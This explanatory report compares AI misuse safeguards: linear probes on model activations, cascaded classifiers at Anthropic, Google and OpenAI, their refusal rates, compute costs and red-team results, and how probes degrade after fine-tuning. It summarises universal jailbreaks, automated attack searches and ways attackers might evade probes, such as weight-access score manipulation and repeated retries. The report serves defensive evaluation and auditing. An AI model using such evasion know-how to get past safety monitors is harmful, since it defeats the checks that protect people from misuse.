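Anthropic first replaced both classifiers with one exchange classifier, and then built its cascade of two language models. Finally, it replaced the smaller of the two with a linear probe. The oldest system in this comparison is Anthropic's own later version of the 2025 design:

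| System | Compute (oldest = 100) | Live traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found | Per 1,000 red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

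Anthropic gave its testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A serious weakness here means an attack that got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

### A month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic

Anthropic tried the last system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which a system normally scores live traffic without acting on its verdicts. The probe read Sonnet 4.5's activations during every exchange. When its score passed a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 read the exchange too, and the system combined their raw scores:

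final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The classifier can outweigh the probe only if its score is further from zero. If the probe's score is +4 and the classifier's is −4, the final score is +0.4. The classifier's score would have to be below about −4.9 to make the final score negative. Anthropic has not published the threshold the final score must pass for a refusal.

The probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the classifier, and the system refused 0.05% of all queries. About 99% of the probe's flags therefore did not lead to a refusal, so the probe could not have been used alone at this threshold.

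Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. The figure therefore includes any harmful requests the system correctly refused. The difference is small as long as harmful requests are rare. The trial provides no estimate of recall because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges the system let through.

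### Where the eightfold saving comes from

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that the system with a probe used about an eighth as much compute as the cascade of two language models. The saving follows from the escalation rates. Take the cost of running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on all traffic as 1:

| | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models, 10% escalated | 0.333 | 0.100 | 0.433 |
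| Probe first, 5.5% escalated | about 0 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

The total drops from 0.433 to 0.055, a 7.9-fold saving. Most of this comes from no longer running a language model on every exchange. If the probe had also escalated 10% of traffic, the total would have been 0.100, a 4.3-fold saving. The lower escalation rate accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8.

The same arithmetic reproduces Anthropic's relative compute figures. If 0.433 units correspond to 27.8, one unit is about 64, and 5.5% of 64 is 3.5.

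Anthropic also reports a more than 40-fold reduction in cost compared with the single exchange classifier, but only part of it came from the probe. The exchange classifier ran on Claude Haiku 3.5 and cost 150. A classifier on Haiku 4.5 with faster software would have cost about 64 if it had run on all traffic, a 2.3-fold reduction without any probe. (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues put this gain at threefold, slightly more than their other figures imply.) Putting a probe in front of the newer classifier cut the cost a further 18-fold.

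That factor is much smaller than the hundredfold reduction in the team's offline tests, where about 1% of exchanges would have reached the classifier. Anthropic's live threshold sends more than five times that share to the classifier.

Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add roughly 1% to the compute of Claude Opus 4. The trial used Sonnet 4.5, which belongs to a cheaper line of models, so the same classifier would probably add a larger percentage to Sonnet's compute.

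### Two refusal rates for the older system

Anthropic describes the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. However, its comparison of the four systems lists a refusal rate of 0.073% for the older design, which would make the drop 32%.

The two figures for the older design measure different things, and they come from different classifiers, thresholds and traffic. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals that the original classifiers caused on a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's later version refused 0.073% of live traffic in its first week of use, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

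The 0.073% rate is the better baseline because Anthropic measured all four systems on live traffic. But the rates come from different periods, when users may have been asking about different things. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also attribute the newest system's 0.05% rate to the month-long trial in one place but to the first week after deployment in another.

The system with a probe refused 0.050% of traffic, compared with 0.036% for the cascade of two language models. That is 140 more refusals per million queries, though the system with a probe used one-eighth of the compute. Some of the extra refusals may have been correct, but Anthropic does not say how many.

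### What the red-teaming can and cannot show

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the system that included a probe, making about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found a universal attack that got the system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

The rate of 0.005 weaknesses per thousand attempts was the lowest of the four systems, but it is based on a single discovery. If this system were as weak as the cascade of two language models, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 serious weaknesses on average, with a 48% chance of revealing one or none. Even if it were as weak as the oldest system, that chance would be about 12%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but one person makes many related attempts, which makes the comparison even less certain.

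Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers sample questions with the marking criteria. It raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on only a few questions. These changes probably made the testers more effective, so the older systems may have had an easier test.

The results do not show how much the probe contributed either. Between the third system and the fourth, Anthropic replaced the first stage, lowered the escalation rate and began combining the two scores. It also changed the protected model from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose refusal training may be stronger or weaker. To measure the probe's contribution, testers would have to attack two systems that differ only in the first stage. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made such comparisons only on recorded attacks.

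Participants in the bounty programme found no universal attack that got past the cascade of two language models and drew a detailed answer to every question, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool than text classifiers, because manipulating a model's internal activations is more difficult than manipulating its output. These tests did not compare the two under direct attack, so they do not show whether this is true. Attackers who adapt to a known detector remain a problem for both.

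During development and red-teaming, the team found that bugs in the software around the probe and classifier could let attacks through. They recommend testing the system end to end, because even a perfect classifier won't help if the software doesn't apply it correctly.

### Claude Fable 5 and wider safeguards

In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic used the same two-stage design against cyberattacks. To train the classifiers, it collected prohibited exchanges, modified them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and added attacks written by automated red-teamers. It gave more weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

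Blocks can come late in such tasks. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known bugs in a browser's code into working attacks. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. It is unclear from that average whether the model had already produced something useful to an attacker.

The red-team results varied with the testers and their tools:

| Testers | Outcome |
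|---|---|
| Public bounty, about 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on a single task |
| Private bounty, 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Completed 5% of short cyber tasks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Answers to single harmful questions within hours; some multi-step attacks after about two more days |

The automated attacker completed 73% of the tasks on Claude Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, each with its own default safeguards. At the time of the release, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was still testing and had not yet completed long tasks reliably.

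The public bounty is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Participants attacked Claude Opus 4.8, which used the same classifier as Fable 5 but a probe trained on its own activations. They had no programmatic access for automating attacks, and after a block they could not return to an earlier point in the conversation.

Anthropic's account of this design omits the escalation rate and compute cost. The earlier trial's 0.05% refusal rate is a poor estimate for Fable 5, whose classifiers cover much broader topics. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's August revision of the biology classifier addressed such false alarms.

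Anthropic still aimed to block the same risky cyber exchanges in the later Fable 5.1, but allowed some searching for vulnerabilities. A difference in refusals between the two versions would therefore partly reflect this rule change.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google also uses probes against cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed this deployment, which they call successful.

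The paper gives no refusal rate or escalation rate from live traffic to support that word. It also doesn't report which of its probe designs Google chose, or whether a language model checks the probe's flags. "Informed" could mean that the deployed probe differs from all of those in the paper. The published experiments concern requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are not evidence of what Google uses to protect Gemini 4, or of how well Google's probes judge answers.

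The deployment shows that Google could pass activations to a probe in a large service, but it adds no evidence to the offline comparison of probe and language-model accuracy.

### OpenAI's topic classifier and safety reasoner

In OpenAI's 2025 systems for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, a fast classifier first decided whether a conversation was about a dangerous field such as biology, and a more expensive model then judged only the conversations that were. Anthropic's first stage looks for attempts to obtain harmful material, which is harder than identifying the topic.

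A classifier that detects only the topic of a conversation does not have to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same subject, a distinction that detectors that use little compute often get wrong. Schwarz's probes, for example, caught nearly all harmful requests but also flagged most legitimate ones on the same subjects. A topic classifier should flag both, although doing so would be a serious fault in a detector that blocks users. To evade a topic classifier, an attacker has to hide the subject of the conversation, which may be harder than hiding the intent.

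The drawback of screening by topic is that the escalation rate can't fall below the topic's share of traffic. If 15% of a service's traffic concerns computer security, even a perfect topic classifier must send that 15% to the second stage. On a service that programmers use heavily, this could cost considerably more than Anthropic's 5.5%.

OpenAI added classifiers that read activations in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes them for Sol and Terra, two of the three models in the GPT-5.6 family. Luna, the cheapest, kept only the older kind of topic classifier. OpenAI trains the activation classifiers separately for each model and uses them in two ways:

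- Some identify the topic, alongside the older classifier. If either flags the content, it goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to decide which category of threat an answer falls into and whether to block it.
- In higher-risk uses, others watch for signs that the model is about to write something harmful. The system then pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check takes place. It blocks the answer if the check confirms the harm and otherwise resumes.

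With the second method, a false alarm makes the user wait briefly instead of causing a refusal. OpenAI does not describe the size or design of these classifiers, so they may be more elaborate than linear probes.

OpenAI tested the combined system on difficult examples that experts had checked:

| What the system judged | Recall, biology | Recall, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 87.7% | 74.9% |
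| Answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

If "overall" counts a case as caught when the system flags either the request or the answer, checking requests added less than one percentage point to recall in cybersecurity. Overall recall would have been about 95% if the two checks' misses were unrelated, so they must have missed mostly the same cases. The recall figures cover the whole system, so they don't show what the activation classifiers contributed. OpenAI also built the test from hard and borderline cases, so the system may catch a different share of the harm in ordinary traffic.

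OpenAI did not publish a false positive rate with these figures. It reports that the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. It acknowledges that this inconveniences harmless users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

The blocking system greatly weakened one attack, a universal jailbreak that OpenAI found through an automated search using more than 700,000 GPU hours. The jailbreak barely affected the model's abilities. The jailbroken model completed 83% of the tasks on a cybersecurity benchmark with blocking turned off, 10% with the safeguards on, and none after OpenAI patched the weakness. The last figure is for an attack OpenAI already knew about, so it doesn't measure protection against new ones.

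The UK AI Security Institute found new universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours. Its testers could see the safety reasoner's chain of thought, the exact policy and the classifiers' verdicts, none of which real attackers can see. OpenAI worked to block the reported attacks, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. Its results for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 can't be used to rank the two companies' safeguards, because the testers had different access and different amounts of time.

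### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the same two stages and pausing mechanism, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Much of the new work went into the model itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of high-risk users to detect abuse spread over several conversations, which a detector that scores each exchange separately would miss.

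An outside test shows the cost of stricter safeguards. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, had one list of biology requests that a model should refuse and another that it should answer:

| Model with safeguards | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

Astra refused more of the harmful requests, but its refusals of harmless ones rose from 1% to almost 5%. SecureBio counted the model's own refusals as well as blocks by the safeguards, so either could have caused the change.

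In cybersecurity, OpenAI deliberately blocks some work that defenders need, and it relies partly on checking who the user is to decide what to allow. With the default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a sample attack to prove that a vulnerability is real. It completed 92% for vetted users of Daybreak Blue, a programme with looser restrictions.

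## What follows from a probe's need for access to the model's internals?

Only whoever runs the protected model has access to its activations. This can be the company serving the model or, if the developer has released the weights (the model's learned numbers), anyone with the hardware to host a copy. A customer who uses the model through an interface receives only text, which isn't enough to compute a probe score.

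The customer can still run a language-model classifier on the requests and answers. But if the company hides the model's reasoning from customers, it has an advantage because its own classifier can also read that reasoning.

### What a text classifier can do from outside

A text classifier can judge a request before the protected model processes any of it. Chen built COGNIT-Guard to do this as a gateway in front of models that the operator may not host. Its 322-million-parameter model wrongly flagged 85 of 238 harmless legal and compliance questions before training on such questions, and one afterwards.

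Screening requests before the model reads them saves little computation, because harmful requests are rare. An operator that blocks one request in a thousand this way saves roughly 0.1% of the model's work. A probe can also classify a request before the model writes anything. Early screening matters more when the operator forwards requests to another company's model, since it may want to keep some requests from leaving its own systems. Chen lists delays of 45 to 90 milliseconds for probes, but that is the time the protected model needs to read the prompt, which users wait for even without a probe.

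One text classifier can also cover several models, while each model needs its own probe. Anthropic used the same classifier for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but trained a separate probe for each. But a classifier that works with any model may still handle only some subjects well. Training on legal questions lowered the accuracy of Chen's classifier on a general safety test from 60.3% to 56.8%, until Chen mixed general examples back in.

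### Replay and its cost

Someone without access to the protected model's activations can run the text of its conversations through a second model that they host, and attach a probe to that one. This is called replay. The probe uses the second model's activations, so the two together are a kind of text classifier.

The replay tests in *When Do Model Internals Help?* used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the second model. The rolling probe nearly matched the fine-tuned classifier on answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but it did worse on 817 answers from a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model:

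| Detector | AUROC | Recall / actual FPR, aiming for 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling probe, by replay | 0.887 | 56.4% / 3.2% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.955 | 85.3% / 6.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.916 | 81.4% / 12.4% |

The other three probes had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.78. The probes had more information than the classifiers, because the replayed text included the model's hidden reasoning. Including that reasoning may have made the probes less accurate, since their training examples contained none.

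Replay also removes the probes' saving in computation. Running an average exchange of 442 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 28 trillion operations. That is about eight times the 3.4 trillion Qwen3Guard uses for an average exchange, and four times the 7.0 trillion the fine-tuned classifier uses. The probes read layer 48 of 64, so stopping replay there would save a quarter of the operations, but it would still take far more than either classifier.

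One advantage of replay over an ordinary probe is that the second model stays the same when someone updates the protected one. After ordinary fine-tuning had undone much of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's safety training, two jailbreaks succeeded against it 50% of the time on average. Blocking the answers that the replayed probe flagged cut their success rate to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. But a text classifier has the same advantage. In a similar test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen3Guard stopped at least as many attacks as the replayed probe, with fewer false alarms.

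### Why a probe fits only one version of a model

A probe's weights describe a direction in the activations of one model. A probe with 3,584 weights cannot be applied to a model with 5,120 activations per token. Even two models of equal width represent harm in different directions, because each learned its own during training.

Updating a model can also move these directions. Suppose a layer has only two activations and the probe's weights are w = (1, 0), with a threshold of 0:

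| Effect of the update | Harmful text | Harmless text | Probe scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 2 and −2 |
| Rotation by 90° | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | 0 and 0 |
| Shift by 3 | (5, 0) | (1, 0) | 5 and 1 |

After the rotation, the old probe gives the two texts the same score, even though they are as far apart as before. A new probe with w = (0, 1) would separate them. After the shift, the old probe still ranks the texts correctly, so its AUROC is unchanged, but it now flags the harmless one.

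### Old probes on updated models

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how much routine updates damage probes. Duan trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt, at six layers of Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes requests and personal data, and to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways and retested the unchanged probes in 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and training sample.

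Five of the updates quantized the models, storing their numbers at lower precision to make them cheaper to run. The other seven used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, without changing the original weights. Three were adapters for general instruction following, safer refusals and the removal of personal data. Three more merged these adapters into the models' weights, and the last, QLoRA, added a safety adapter to a quantized model.

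Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop, and any probe that ended below 0.70 as unusable:

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, INT8 and NF4 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, GPTQ and AWQ | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, W8A8 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
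| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization did little damage, probably because it is designed to preserve the model's behaviour, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change it. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the damage from fine-tuning comes from the new weights, not from how the software applies them.

The frequency of big drops also varied by task. They affected 57% of the combinations for personal data, 36% for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes requests and 8% for telling unsafe prompts from safe look-alikes. These rates include quantization. For fine-tuning alone, Duan's totals imply a rate of 50% to 54% for harmful prompts.

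For harmful prompts, the median loss of recall at 1% FPR was 10 percentage points across all updates. This figure is rough because the test had at most 150 harmless prompts, so 1% FPR amounts to only one or two false positives. In a smaller check, probes that read the model's answers lost 0.082 AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes that read prompts. The larger loss is a concern for services that monitor answers.

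The updates mostly moved the information without destroying it, as in the rotation example. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance.

Duan tested small updates to two small models, but not a switch to a new generation of model. The new model's layers may differ in number and width, so the old probe may not fit at all.

### Predicting and repairing the damage

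Duan also tried to predict which probes an update would damage, so that operators could test those first. The predictors used only facts available before testing the updated model, such as the type of update, the task, the layer and the distance between the average activations of the two classes. Duan measured how well the predicted order of damage matched the real one with Spearman's rank correlation, and compared the predictors with simple tables of past averages:

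| Left out of the predictor's training | Best table of averages | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One task | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

An operator who had time to retest only 30% of the probes would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops by using the predictor than by choosing probes with a simpler method. On an unfamiliar model, however, the predictor was barely better than the averages, and its improvement fell short of the 0.05 that Duan had set in advance as the threshold for success.

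The cheapest repair needs no labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new versions of a model and fitted a matrix A that maps the new activations, h′, back to the old ones, h:

A h′ ≈ h

The old probe then scores A h′. For a linear probe, this adds nothing to the running cost, because

w·(A h′) = (Aᵀw)·h′

and the operator can simply store Aᵀw as the probe's new weights. In the rotation example, Aᵀw is (0, 1), the weights that separate the texts perfectly.

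Duan tested the repair on 216 combinations. The probe was still good enough in 105 of them, and the matrix repaired it in the other 111. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the results were much better than it required. Probes for harmful prompts ended with AUROCs of 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the update. An operator would still have to check the threshold after a repair.

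### Training a new probe instead

Training a probe for a new model takes little extra work, because the operator can run the same labelled texts through that model. Kramár and colleagues list 3,175 training examples for their Gemini probes, but the total excludes harmless look-alikes that they also describe as training data. They trained the probes on small machines instead of the large clusters needed to host Gemini.

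Sadhu and colleagues repeated their calibration, with ten labelled pairs per domain, on nine models, including versions of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for medicine and code. The AUROC was between 0.948 and 0.962 on all nine. With saved activations, refitting took seconds. But choosing the layer and the threshold required additional, larger labelled sets, each a fifth of a domain's 73 to 500 pairs. The task was also fairly easy, since a word-count model had an AUROC of 0.896 on it, so ten pairs may not be enough to separate dangerous biology from ordinary research.

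Testing the new probe can take far more computation than training it. Google DeepMind's 3,175 training examples contain at most 32 million tokens in total if none is longer than 10,000 tokens, while its 812 long harmless test prompts contain over 730 million. Skipping the tests would be risky, because Fomin found that the same training examples can produce a much worse probe on another model.

An operator can keep the same text classifier when the protected model changes, but should test it again, since the new model may write differently and be vulnerable to different jailbreaks.

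### Fitting a probe into the serving system

Developers can access the activations by attaching a hook, a small function that the serving software calls each time a chosen layer finishes running. The hook either scores the activations itself or copies them to wherever the probe runs. Servers process tokens from many users at once, so the system also has to match each score to its conversation and send any alarm to the software that can stop the answer.

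With prompt caching, a server can reuse the model's stored results for earlier turns when a conversation continues. These results normally do not include the activations a probe reads, so the probe does not process the earlier tokens again. The operator has to save the probe's running score along with the cache, or later scores will not reflect the earlier turns. For an attention probe, this takes only two numbers per head.

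A probe that reads one layer, like Google DeepMind's, needs one hook into the model, while Anthropic's probe needs access to every layer, on every processor that holds part of the model. Duan's probes each read a single layer, so the study cannot show whether combining layers makes a probe more or less sensitive to updates.

Sadhu and colleagues report a scoring time of about zero milliseconds for their probe, but call this a lower bound because they did not measure the hook, the memory needed to store activations or the time needed to move them. Kramár and colleagues thank 15 people for their work on adding probes to Gemini's live service. Much of that work should carry over to later probes, since they can use the same hooks.

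### Can attackers manipulate activations they cannot see?

*Safety Beyond the Interface* argues that defenders have an advantage because activations are "structurally inaccessible" to attackers who can only send text. But these attackers still choose the text that produces the activations, and when a block is visible, they learn that their attempt failed. The paper's experiments do not test the argument, because they used only the plain requests in the WildJailbreak dataset, not the disguised ones. The paper leaves robustness to attack for future work.

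A better argument for probes is that they read the activations of the protected model, which has to understand a disguised request for the attacker to get a useful answer. This can help when the request is in a cipher that a small classifier may be unable to decode. However, a probe responds only to the patterns it learned in training, and the model may understand a request without producing them, as happened in Wang and colleagues' tests.

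The evidence is mixed. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, found that probes withstood attacks better than text classifiers did, whatever access the attacker had. It also found that the two made unrelated errors, which is a reason to combine them. However, it predates newer guard models such as Qwen3Guard.

Google DeepMind's results are less favourable to probes. The selected probe missed twice as many rewritten attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and those attacks used only text. The team also gave an attacking model up to ten turns, telling it after each one whether it had got past the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. This worked no better than repeating the first turn independently. Better instructions for the attacking model raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%. Attackers can therefore succeed by trying repeatedly, without access to activations.

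Access to the model's weights makes attacks on a probe easier. Sadhu and colleagues used this access to search for text that would raise a probe's score, which removed the benefit of using the probe to choose between answers. The danger is greatest for companies that serve open models, because an attacker can download the same model, train a similar probe and test attacks on it before attacking the real service.

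### Checking a company's detector from outside

Sadhu and colleagues conclude that their probe suits a company monitoring its own model, not a third-party auditor. An auditor who has a probe's weights but no access to the model cannot compute the probe's scores, but can run a text classifier on any text if the company hands it over.

An auditor can test the whole service without the company's help. If the service blocks none of 3,000 harmless requests, its false positive rate on requests of that kind is probably below 0.1%, because a service with a rate of 0.1% would block at least one 95% of the time. The auditor can also send harmful requests and count how many get a useful answer. But these tests measure the combined effect of the model's own refusals and all the detectors. In a cascade where a flag from the probe only triggers a second classifier, the auditor cannot see the escalation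 rate or tell which stage missed an attack.

If the company shares transcripts, the auditor can check them with its own text classifier, or replay them through a model whose internals it can access and apply a probe. The cost of replay matters little for a few thousand conversations. Either method could reveal harm that the company's system missed, but neither would test the company's probe.

To test that probe, the auditor needs the company either to run chosen texts through the protected model and return the scores or to provide controlled access to the model. The auditor also needs evidence that this model is the version customers use. About half of the probes for harmful prompts performed much worse after Duan's fine-tuning, so the company should have the probe retested each time it fine-tunes the model.
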